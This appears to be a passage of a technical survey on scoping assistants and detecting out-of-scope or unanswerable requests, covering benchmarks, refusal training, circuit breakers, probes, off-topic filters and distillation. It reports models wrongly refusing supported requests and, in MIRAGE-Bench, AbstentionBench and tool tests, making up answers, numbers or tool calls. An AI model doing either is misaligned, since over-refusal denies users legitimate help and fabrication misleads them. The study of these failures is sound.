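More recent studies have not settled whether LLMs or small classifiers are better at refusing. In the hospital test, Castillo-López and colleagues also compared BERT alone, trained on ten examples per intent, with LLMs that received no examples. BERT's OOS F1 was 40.7%, compared with 35.9% for the best LLM, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The percentages imply that BERT caught 23 of the 27 unsupported utterances but also refused 63 of the 133 supported ones, while the LLM caught seven and wrongly refused five. BERT's higher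 F1 is therefore no reason to prefer it, since a hospital could hardly use a receptionist that turned away almost half of the valid questions.

The television corpus gave a similar result. BERT's out-of-scope F1 was 49.4%, against 38.7% for the best LLM, but BERT labelled only 10.5% of supported utterances correctly. People scored 62.8% on out-of-scope utterances and 64.3% on supported ones. Castillo-López and colleagues suspect that overlapping intents caused these low scores, so some of the models' errors probably come from unclear labels.

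Frontier models can also miss many inputs that fit no category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted reports of security incidents into a fixed list of risks, and about 38% of the reports fit none of them. The project's existing classifier could not output "out of scope", so it caught none of these reports. A frontier model caught 49%. Incident reports are longer and more technical than customer requests, but this result is a reason not to treat Claude's 85.6% as typical.

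The study by Grote and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, because the LLMs and the small classifiers both had only five labelled examples per intent. The LLMs had between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and each LLM prompt included the five examples most similar to the request. The three classifiers learned a rejection threshold from validation data that also contained held-out intents. Across BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64 (a set of home-assistant requests), the LLMs often matched or beat the classifiers. Llama 3.1 8B was the weakest LLM, and no classifier was consistently the best.

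Grote and colleagues then took a majority vote among the LLMs and another among the classifiers. The LLM vote was right on 92.9% of supported requests and 42.0% of unsupported ones, compared with 86.3% and 38.0% for the classifier vote. The LLMs used the implicit prompt without examples of unsupported requests. The explicit prompt without such examples catches more unsupported requests, so it could have raised the LLMs' recall but also caused more false refusals.

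The LLMs and the classifiers mostly caught different requests. Both groups recognised 19.4% of the unsupported requests, the LLMs alone recognised another 22.6%, the classifiers alone another 18.6%, and neither recognised the remaining 39.4%. Refusing whenever either group voted to refuse would have raised recall to 60.6%, but it would also have produced every false refusal made by either group.

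## Keeping a general-purpose assistant to one job

A small classifier mishandles unsupported requests because it can only choose among its labels. An assistant built on a general LLM has the opposite problem, because it can answer nearly anything. If a shop's customer asks for help with a Python program, the assistant will probably write a working one, even though it should decline. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) mentions shopping bots that already give coding advice, and uses the term *scoping* for making a model answer only requests that belong to its job.

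Even a good answer to an off-topic request can cause trouble. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) warn in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* that an assistant may give medical or legal advice that its operator never meant to offer. A chat assistant also writes free text instead of picking an intent from a list, so a program can't catch the error by checking the reply against a list.

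### Telling the model its job

The easiest method is a *system prompt*, which is text from the developer that the model reads before the user's messages. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt describes the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, and how it should decline, with examples.

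Each assistant received 50 supported questions, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked. All the assistants also received the same 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. This test is easy because a chemistry question with four answer options is far out of scope for a bank's assistant and looks nothing like a customer's message.

The table gives the English results for Qwen-3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. In reasoning mode, a model writes out its thinking before it answers.

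| Parameters | Off-topic refused | Supported refused | Off-topic refused, reasoning | Supported refused, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36.7% | 26.2% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 18.5% | 18.4% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| 4 billion | 59.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% | 11.0% |
| 8 billion | 99.0% | 12.5% | 47.7% | 1.7% |
| 14 billion | 98.6% | 4.1% | 60.5% | 1.6% |
| 30 billion | 81.9% | 15.4% | 99.5% | 17.9% |
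| 32 billion | 96.5% | 3.7% | 37.9% | 6.7% |
| 235 billion | 99.3% | 1.0% | – | – |

Without reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model refused off-topic and supported questions equally often. The 0.6-billion model refused more off-topic questions, but it also refused a quarter of the supported ones. Refusal rates for the two kinds of question first differed clearly at 4 billion parameters, and most models with 8 billion or more refused nearly all off-topic questions.

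Those sizes don't carry over to other model families. Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused 25.5% of the off-topic questions, and Gemma-3 with 12 billion refused 39.4%. Mistral with 24 billion refused 99.9%, but it also refused 26.9% of the supported questions.

Reasoning lowered refusal of off-topic questions in five of the seven model sizes tested with and without it, and raised refusal in the other two. Lei and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify accepting a request, but that can't explain the increases in the 4- and 30-billion-parameter models. Some of the changes reflect how readily the model refuses any question. The 4-billion model, for example, refused more off-topic and supported questions alike. The 32-billion model refused far fewer off-topic questions and slightly more supported ones, so it got worse at telling them apart.

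### Closed models and the combined score

Lei and colleagues combine the two rates into one score. If A is the share of supported questions the assistant accepts and R is the share of off-topic questions it refuses, the score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

An assistant scores zero if it answers everything or refuses everything. The overall refusal rate, R, is the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. Most models refuse disguised off-topic questions less often than plain ones.

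| Model | Plain off-topic refused | Supported refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 5.2% | 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98.9% | 3.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 1.0% | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.6% | 35.2% | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 0.2% | 97.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 0.1% | 60.1 |

The three flagship models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1) refused at least 95% of plain off-topic questions and few supported ones. Of the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini refused a third of the supported questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered almost every off-topic one. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones.

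The score can mislead an operator whose customers have no reason to disguise off-topic questions. Without reasoning, Qwen-3 scored 79.3 with 8 billion parameters and 77.8 with 235 billion. The smaller model scored higher only because it refused more of the disguised questions. The larger model refused slightly more of the plain off-topic questions and wrongly refused far fewer supported ones.

The job described in the prompt also affects how often a model refuses. Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters refused 69.7% of plain off-topic questions on average over the 21 assistants, but 99.6% as the human-resources helper. A team therefore can't use a model's average to predict how often its own assistant will refuse.

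A model can also become less likely to refuse off-topic questions once a conversation has gone off-topic. Lei and colleagues gave the human-resources helper a disguised off-topic question that the model was likely to accept, then a plain one. Llama's refusal rate for the plain questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0% and Qwen-3 30B's from 99.9% to 80.6%, while Mistral's hardly changed.

### Reminding the model after the question

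Lei and colleagues tried adding two instructions to the end of the user's message. The first is to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. The second is to reduce the user's question to its shortest form before responding. Neither requires training. The table shows the effect of the first instruction on English questions.

| Model | Plain off-topic refused, before | After | Supported refused, before | After |
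|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.7% | 98.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 81.9% | 99.8% | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| Phi-4 15B | 83.7% | 98.8% | 4.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 94.2% | 97.4% | 26.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 99.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98.9% | 100% | 3.3% | 43.4% |

The reminder does much more good than harm for Llama. It does more harm than good for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at least on plain questions, because the model had almost no off-topic errors left to fix and began to refuse more than two in five supported questions. The effect also depends on language. With the reminder, Mistral refused 20% of supported questions in English but 81% in Hindi, up from 33% in Hindi without it.

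Asking for a shorter question made Gemma-3 more lenient, although the same instruction can make another model stricter. Gemma-3's refusal rate fell from 94.2% to 63.8% on plain off-topic questions and from 26.3% to 7.3% on supported ones.

### Training the model to decline

A team that can change the model's weights, or at least read its activations, has more options. Yunis and colleagues compared these options on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. They put some types of task in an *accept set* and others in a *reject set*, usually with 2,048 training prompts in each. They also tested the model on types in neither set, to see whether it had learned to refuse unfamiliar tasks or only the ones it was trained to refuse.

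Every method used a short system prompt naming the supported tasks and instructing the model to answer all other requests with "I cannot answer that." Supervised refusal training adds examples from which the model learns to give the dataset's answer to prompts in the accept set and the fixed refusal to prompts in the reject set.

Preference training uses the same material in pairs, each containing the dataset's answer to a prompt and a refusal. The answer is the preferred reply if the prompt is supported, and the refusal is preferred if the prompt is unsupported. Yunis and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the preferred reply while staying close to its original behaviour.

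A *probe* uses a language model's internal vectors to classify requests as supported or unsupported, leaving the model itself unchanged. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector for every token. The probe averages these vectors within each layer, scales each average to length one and joins the averages into a single vector. A small network then uses this vector to accept or reject the request. The method resembles the detectors that score a classifier's internal vectors, except that the probe is trained on both supported and unsupported requests.

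*Circuit breakers*, a method that Zou and colleagues devised for dangerous requests, changes the internal vectors themselves. Let r(x) be the model's vector for a prompt before training and r′(x) the vector afterwards. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

loss on supported prompts = ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖²

loss on unsupported prompts = max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x)))

The loss on supported prompts is zero if their vectors stay where they were. The loss on unsupported prompts starts at one because the new vector is initially identical to the old one, so their cosine is one. It reaches zero once the two vectors are at a right angle. The rest of the network then receives input it can't use, and the output breaks down. A model trained this way repeated "words TV" over and over when asked to write a letter to its younger self.

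Yunis and colleagues count such repetition as a refusal because the user gets no answer to the off-topic request. The assistant would look broken to a customer, so an operator would have to detect the repetition and replace it with a proper message.

### Refusing tasks that were not in training

Yunis and colleagues tested two accept sets with Mistral-7B-Instruct. One had mathematics word problems and programming-style tasks, where the model works out the result of a described function. The other had six types of classification and writing task, such as sentiment analysis, summarisation and story composition. Each accept set served as the reject set for the other. The "unfamiliar" columns give the share of prompts from task types outside both sets that the model refused.

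| Method | Mathematics and programming: unfamiliar refused | Supported refused | Classification and writing: unfamiliar refused | Supported refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 28% | 16% | 42% | 10% |
| Supervised training | 52% | 0% | 28% | 1% |
| Preference training | 78% | 1% | 54% | 1% |
| Supervised training, then circuit breakers | 64% | 26% | 54% | 7% |
| Probe | 93% | 4% | 91% | 19% |
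| Circuit breakers | 96% | 16% | 79% | 10% |

Every method except the system prompt refused at least 95% of held-out prompts from the task types in its reject set, so testing only on those types would have made these methods look almost equally good. On unfamiliar types, their refusal rates differed widely. When the supported job was classification and writing, the model with supervised training refused fewer unfamiliar prompts than the model with only a system prompt. It had learned to decline word problems and programming tasks, but learning to comply with six other types of request may also have made it more willing to comply in general.

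Circuit breakers wrongly refused the same share of supported prompts as the system prompt did, 16% and 10% in the two settings. The method holds the vectors for supported prompts in place, so it also preserves the mistakes the model already made on those prompts. Supervised training removed nearly all of these refusals. It also improved the answers, raising the average task score from 0.15 to 0.26 in mathematics and programming and from 0.25 to 0.46 in classification and writing.

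The percentages for unfamiliar tasks come from only two types of task, because eight of the ten types that Yunis and colleagues used were in the accept and reject sets. The remaining two were question answering and Alpaca, a set of general requests such as writing a recipe. Some general writing requests are arguably close to story composition, so an assistant whose job includes writing could reasonably accept them. The results for classification and writing may therefore understate how well the methods work.

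These results also come from a 2024 experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model and a very short system prompt. The flagship models that Lei and colleagues tested refused nearly all plain off-topic questions without extra training, although the prompts were much more detailed and the questions were easier to recognise as off-topic. Training is therefore most useful to teams that run small open models.

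### The value of varied refusals

The reject set for mathematics and programming contained six types of task, while the one for classification and writing contained two. This could explain why models given supervised training refused 52% of unfamiliar prompts in the first case and 28% in the second, but the supported tasks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Yunis and colleagues tested the effect of variety by dividing a fixed number of refusal examples among more and more types of task. Supervised training improved greatly as variety increased. Circuit breakers worked comparatively well with few types but less well with many, perhaps because it is hard to push many kinds of request away from their old vectors at once. Most methods needed little data, sometimes as few as 128 prompts. A team would therefore gain more from finding new kinds of request to refuse than from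 writing more examples of the same kind, as with the artificial outliers for small classifiers.

The examples of requests to refuse also need to include some that are close to the supported job. In another test, the model was meant to do only one task within a type, such as summarising news, and refuse everything else, including other kinds of summary. The trained methods generally got the model to refuse other summarisation tasks when the examples included some. Without those examples, supervised and preference training failed on these tasks, but the probe and circuit breakers still did well.

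Circuit breakers are difficult to tune because small changes in the number of training steps changed the results sharply, and the best layers to alter differed between models. The probe is more stable, but it did poorly on a one-billion-parameter model and often refuses supported requests. Yunis and colleagues recommend supervised training or a probe when varied refusal examples are available.

### A separate off-topic filter

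A filter decides whether a request is on topic before the assistant sees it, so a team can add or update one without changing the model, even if the model is closed. Chua and colleagues built a filter that takes the system prompt and the user's message and returns the probability that the message is off-topic. Because it reads the system prompt, the same filter can serve many assistants.

A new assistant has no real messages to train on, so Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o generate them. It produced more than two million pairs of system prompt and user message, about half of them off-topic. They trained two small models on only a small part of this data. One processes the prompt and the message together. The other, with 33 million parameters, processes them separately and then compares them.

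On about 17,000 held-out pairs, the filter that reads both texts together had 99% precision and recall. GPT-4o, given only an instruction to refuse off-topic messages, had 94% precision and 97% recall. With half of the messages off-topic, those figures imply false-refusal rates of about 1% for the filter and 6% for GPT-4o. If only 1% of messages were off-topic, though, about half of the filter's refusals would be wrong. The filter takes 31 milliseconds per message on a modest graphics card.

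The same LLM generated the training and test messages, which makes the test easy. The filters also did well on messages from other LLMs, with recall between 90% and 99%, but Chua and colleagues report no accuracy figures for messages from real users.

Their test on JailbreakBench, a set of harmless and harmful requests, suggests that the filters respond to more than relevance. They paired each request with a random system prompt, so most of the harmless requests should have been off-topic too. A filter that measured only relevance would flag both kinds and separate them no better than chance. The filter that processes the two texts separately distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.92, so it must also respond to harmful content or its phrasing. This sensitivity may be welcome, but the AUROC is not evidence of good topic detection.

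*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested filters on real messages to a JPMorgan Chase chatbot that answers questions about cash management. The training set had 250 real supported queries and 250 invented off-topic ones, so a filter could learn to recognise invented text instead of off-topic text.

To reduce the risk, they made the invented queries harder to distinguish from real ones. One LLM writes off-topic queries. A second LLM receives one real and one invented query, decides which is which and explains why. An optimiser then revises the first LLM's prompt to avoid the features that identified its queries as invented. The cycle repeats until further changes bring little improvement or it reaches a set limit.

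The test had 154 supported and 46 off-topic queries, all real. *Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for supported and off-topic queries. The counts in the last two columns are approximate because they come from the rounded scores.

| Filter | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Off-topic caught, of 46 | Supported refused, of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B, trained with the full cycle | 76% | 0.66 | 22 | 24 |
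| Gemma-3 1B, trained on queries from a single prompt | 73% | 0.45 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 72% | 0.45 | 2 | 12 |
| *Accepting every query* | *77%* | *0.44* | *0* | *0* |

The trained one-billion-parameter filter caught far more off-topic queries than GPT-5.2, but it missed half of them and refused about one in six supported queries. Accepting every query would have been slightly more accurate. The filter trained without the repeated revisions caught almost no off-topic queries, as one would expect if it had learned to recognize signs of invented text.

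GPT-5.2's result seems inconsistent with GPT-5's refusal of 98.4% of exam questions. The bank's off-topic queries were probably much closer to the supported subject, since they came from people using a cash-management chatbot. The prompt may also have contributed, because another LLM wrote it, whereas the small filter was given 250 examples of what the bank supports. Because there were only 46 off-topic queries, the filter's true recall could be anywhere from about a third to three fifths.

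Short follow-up messages are also hard to filter. A message like "And for the other account?" gives a filter almost nothing to compare with the system prompt unless it also sees the earlier messages. Chua and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. The agency has used their filter internally since September 2024, typically with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

### When no tool fits the request

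Many assistants act by calling *tools*, which are functions the developer describes in the prompt, such as a weather lookup or a database search. A request is out of scope for the tools if none of them can fulfil it. The main benchmark for tool use, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), includes tests of whether a model abstains in such cases.

In one test item, reproduced in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), the user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only function available calculates body mass index. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), a model passes if it explains that no function applies or replies without calling one. A model could therefore pass by working out the area itself, which is harmless here, but if asked about tomorrow's weather with no suitable function, it could also pass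 by making up a forecast.

Version 4 of the benchmark has 240 expert-written and 884 user-contributed items of this kind, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*. They count for only 10% of the overall score, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, so a model that always called a function could in principle score 90%.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) examines what a model does instead of calling a tool. The model can call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always invented. The mismatches between questions and tools are also harder to spot than in the Berkeley test, where the tools often have nothing to do with the question. For example, a model in *When2Call* might have access to student records and receive a question about grades.

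The table's "right call" and "no call" columns come from the Berkeley test. The last column shows the share of questions provided without tools for which the model still preferred to call one.

| Model | Right call when a tool fits | No call when none fits | Calls a tool that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.6% | 46.6% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 40.0% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 36.5% | 57% |
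| Qwen 2.5 3B | 54.8% | 53.1% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.1% | 51.4% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.3% | 61.1% | 23% |
| Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 62.2% | 36.3% | 19% |
| Minitron 8B, with preference training | 62.5% | 78.1% | 1.2% |

Larger models were better at making the right tool call, but not reliably better at withholding a call when no tool fitted, and in the Llama family they were worse. Preference training on examples of all the reply types more than doubled the eight-billion-parameter Minitron model's success when no tool fitted, without reducing its accuracy when one did. Supervised training on similar examples also helped the model withhold calls, but lowered its accuracy at making the right call from 62.2% to 57.5%.

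The figures for invented tools come from comparing the probabilities the model assigns to four ready-made replies, so they may not match what it would write in conversation. The models also date from 2024. Still, the trained Minitron model did better on the Berkeley items than an untrained model nine times its size, so training evidently mattered more than size.

Ordinary tool training can teach a model to call a function even when none fits, because nearly all of its examples end in a call. *Hammer* (2024) reports that as small models became better at choosing functions, they became worse at recognizing when none was suitable. The remedy was to add 7,500 examples in which the correct function was missing from the list and the correct answer was empty. *APIGen* (2024) adds examples in which the function exists but doesn't accept a necessary input, such as a weather lookup that takes a city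 but no date when the user asks about Christmas Day. Both methods produce near out-of-scope requests with little effort, much as holding out intents does for a classifier.

An assistant can also meet an out-of-scope question in the middle of a task. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze agents just as a simulated colleague asked them something their instructions didn't cover, such as which department had organised a meeting. Depending on the model, the agents made up an answer or otherwise ignored the missing information in 27% to 50% of cases, when they should have said that they didn't know. An LLM judged the replies and agreed with human ratings only about three quarters of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

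A developer may limit an autonomous agent's actions as well as its topics. *ScopeBench* (2026) runs each task once without limits, to measure ability, and once with a stated limit that the agent would have to break to succeed. Models of nearly equal ability differed significantly in how often they kept to the limit. Counting failed tasks would not have revealed this, because an agent can break the limit and still fail.

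## Whether small, distilled and large models recognise questions they cannot answer

An assistant may be unable to answer a request that is within its scope, like the earlier question about a bank fee that isn't in its documents. A scope detector should accept that question, so the system needs another way to detect that the model lacks the information.

### Signs of missing knowledge

The cheapest sign is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. An LLM writes an answer as n tokens, each with a probability pᵢ. Multiplying these would penalise long answers, so Zheng and colleagues used their geometric mean in the study of financial names described earlier:

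answer probability = exp((1/n) × Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.71. If the model wraps the same answer in ten formatting tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the mean rises to 0.92, which shows how JSON formatting could mask uncertainty in that study. A low value can also mislead, because a model that can phrase a fact in several ways splits its probability among the phrasings.

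Agreement between repeated answers avoids both problems. The system asks the same question K times with some randomness and computes the share of runs that contain the answer. If four of five runs give a fee of £25, the score is 0.8. A score is *calibrated* if answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.10 to 0.12 for agreement and 0.36 to 0.41 for the probability of the extracted names. But agreement took six times as much computation and missed the repeated mistakes mentioned earlier.

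The system can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of "true" as the score. According to *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed that a suitable prompt can get a model to give a probability that it is correct, and that this probability is better calibrated in larger models. Zheng and colleagues left out confidence stated in words because earlier work had found it systematically too high in small models.

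A trained "I know this" predictor estimates, before a model answers a question, whether the answer will be correct. To build one, developers ask the model many questions with known answers, record which ones it gets right, and train a small network to predict the outcome from the model's internal vectors for each question. Each model needs its own predictor because the training labels depend on which questions that model gets right.

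A larger model's probabilities don't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones better. When Zheng and colleagues increased their language model from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, its F1 for extracting names rose from 37.4% to 46.2% on filings and from 26.7% to 47.7% on tweets. But on filings, the AUROC of whole-output probability for telling right names from wrong ones fell from 0.839 to 0.764. They trained the larger model only once, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

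### Model size on AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 LLMs on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. The models should abstain when nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the answer has changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the user's meaning is unclear, or the background lacks a necessary detail. For example, a dog owner gives a prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable copies of existing mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

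The main measure was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions to which a model gave no definite answer. Precision was generally high, so models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered. An LLM judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Model size had almost no effect on how well models recognised questions they could not answer. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall. GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had the highest averages. These averages combine very different tasks, with recall close to perfect on one set of unknowable questions and close to zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

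More accurate models didn't reliably abstain more often. They did so on problems with missing context, but on questions about recent events they abstained less often when the answer had changed since training. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without significantly reducing precision, so part of the weakness came from the models' default behaviour.

### Reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, even on mathematics. One of the two, s1.1, answered more of the solvable problems correctly than its predecessor, but often made up a missing number when a problem had no solution. Allowing it more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy further, but its abstention got worse on one set of unanswerable problems and did not improve on another.

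The reasoning often mentioned doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, similarly reports that the models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

The reward used in some reasoning training may explain this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 on average, so a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining. In terms of Chow's rule, the reward penalises an error no more than an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

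### When the documents lack the answer

Many assistants answer from documents they retrieve. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the retrieved document is on the right subject but doesn't contain the answer. They call such questions out-of-scope, but a question about a supported subject is in scope as defined here.

An LLM wrote the questions from 2,000 news articles. It listed each article's main claims, then repeatedly guessed at hidden claims without seeing the article. It removed the guesses that the article supported and turned the rest into questions. For example, an article about football injuries led to a question about why a team had drafted a player years earlier. Human checkers confirmed about 95% of the labels in a sample that also included answerable questions. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions for which each model said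 the answer was missing.

| Model | Basic prompt | With two examples | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.9% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0% | 82.0% | 92.0% |

The two Llama 3.1 models differed by less than a point with the basic prompt, but the larger one led by ten points with the step-by-step prompt. Peng and colleagues credit the larger models' reasoning ability, but the step-by-step prompt also told the models to state explicitly when a question couldn't be answered, so either the reasoning steps or that instruction could have caused the gain. The figures also leave out answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

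Peng and colleagues also trained a small classifier on a model's internal vectors, much like the "I know this" predictor but for a question and document together. On 216 hand-checked questions, about half answerable, a classifier built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama was about as accurate as a 70-billion-parameter Llama asked directly. The small model therefore contained the information needed to recognise questions it could not answer.

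This doesn't make the two models equal, because the classifier had about 15,000 labelled training examples and the larger model had none. Answerable and unanswerable questions also came from different prompts, one of which asked for intentionally confusing questions, so the classifier may have learned differences in style. The larger model's prompt was narrower than the task. It asked whether the question mentioned people, places or other entities absent from the document, but a document can mention everything named in a question and still not answer it.

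Results were far worse in a test closer to business use. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from real queries in fields such as law, medicine and energy, and paired them with long lists of instructions about format, tone and evidence. In 227 cases, the retrieved documents were on topic but did not contain enough information to answer the query. Claude Opus 4.5 refused most often of the 13 models, in 42.7% of these cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused in 6.6%. An explicit instruction about handling evidence was associated with a significantly higher refusal rate in only two models.

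The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B refused 18.1 points more often here than the ordinary version, the opposite of reasoning's effect on AbstentionBench. Reasoning may help more with checking whether several documents support an answer than with noticing that a short mathematics problem lacks a number. The models in the two studies were also trained differently. Reasoning also helped in some cases and hurt in others when the Qwen-3 models in the previous section faced off-topic questions, so a team can't assume that turning it on will help.

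### What the distillation loss controls

Many small models are products of *distillation*, in which a small *student* learns to imitate a larger *teacher*. For a classifier, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the loss on one training input as

L = α × L_labels + (1 − α) × L_teacher

L_teacher = −τ² × Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

L_labels is the usual loss for predicting the correct label, and α sets its weight. The teacher's probability for label j is pⱼ and the student's is qⱼ, both computed after dividing the label scores by a temperature τ. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the less likely labels have more influence on training.

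Suppose a user asks for their balance, and the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.90 to balance, 0.07 to transfer and 0.03 to pay bill. The student can learn from these probabilities that the request is more like a transfer than a bill payment, which it could not learn from the label "balance" alone.

Training minimises the sum of these losses over a set D of inputs:

total loss = Σ over x in D of L(x)

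An input outside D adds nothing to the sum. Suppose D contains only supported requests, and the teacher gives a football question probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The system refuses the question because the highest probability is below its threshold of 0.7. One student might reproduce those probabilities, while another gives 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 and so accepts the question. If the two students give identical outputs on D, they have the same loss, so training does not favour the first. The loss doesn't require a student to match the teacher outside D, though agreement usually extends somewhat beyond D because similar inputs tend to get similar outputs.

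*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that distillation transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues from earlier studies, rather than a new experiment, that a student model can match its teacher's test score but lose other abilities, including abstention.

Some detection scores may not carry over from teacher to student, even for inputs in D. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so a student can match its teacher's probabilities exactly and still have different energies and internal vectors. A team that uses an energy or distance score has to set a new threshold for the student.

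Adding unsupported requests to D would extend the loss to them. The teacher's refusals are suitable targets for these requests, because both models have the same job. But if the teacher knows a fee and the student doesn't, copying the teacher's confident answers can train the student to answer such questions without the necessary knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a reliability estimate fitted to the teacher is too optimistic in situations that the teacher can handle and the student can't. A good student should therefore refuse the same unsupported requests as its teacher but abstain on more of the supported ones.

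### Tests of distilled models

Students often fail to match their teachers even on the training inputs. When Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a network of the same design, the two chose the same label for 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and for 83% after 5,000. The two were the same size, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference. With a teacher made of five networks, the best agreement on new images was 86%. Students of a different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as much as its own students did, probably because accurate models tend to choose the same correct labels.

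Among students distilled from teachers made up of several networks, the one that agreed most closely with its teacher was always the best calibrated. Adding random noise or unrelated images to the distillation data reduced both agreement and accuracy, so teams that plan to add unsupported requests may see the same effect. Stanton and colleagues measured agreement and calibration only on familiar kinds of image, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student had learned the teacher's low confidence on unfamiliar ones.

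In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, its smaller distilled version DistilBERT, and other encoders to tell positive from negative film reviews. They then tested how well each model's top softmax probability detected texts from five other datasets. The table shows the false-refusal rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar texts, with the average AUROC in the last row.

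| Unfamiliar texts | DistilBERT | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 39% | 35% | 29% | 22% |
| Multi30K | 37% | 22% | 23% | 61% |
| RTE | 43% | 32% | 29% | 36% |
| SNLI | 38% | 28% | 28% | 29% |
| WMT16 | 56% | 48% | 44% | 65% |
| Average | 42.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% | 43.0% |
| *Average AUROC* | *0.831* | *0.881* | *0.884* | *0.887* |

DistilBERT refused more valid reviews than BERT Base in all five tests. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that distillation can be harmful, but DistilBERT is also smaller, and they did not test an undistilled model of the same size. Distillation hardly affected the Mahalanobis distance in Podolskiy and colleagues' tests, so a team with a distilled encoder has good reason to try a distance score.

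The test doesn't show whether a student would inherit refusals its teacher had learned, because neither model had been trained to refuse. Most of the unfamiliar texts were also very different from film reviews, so the results provide little evidence about out-of-scope requests that resemble film reviews.

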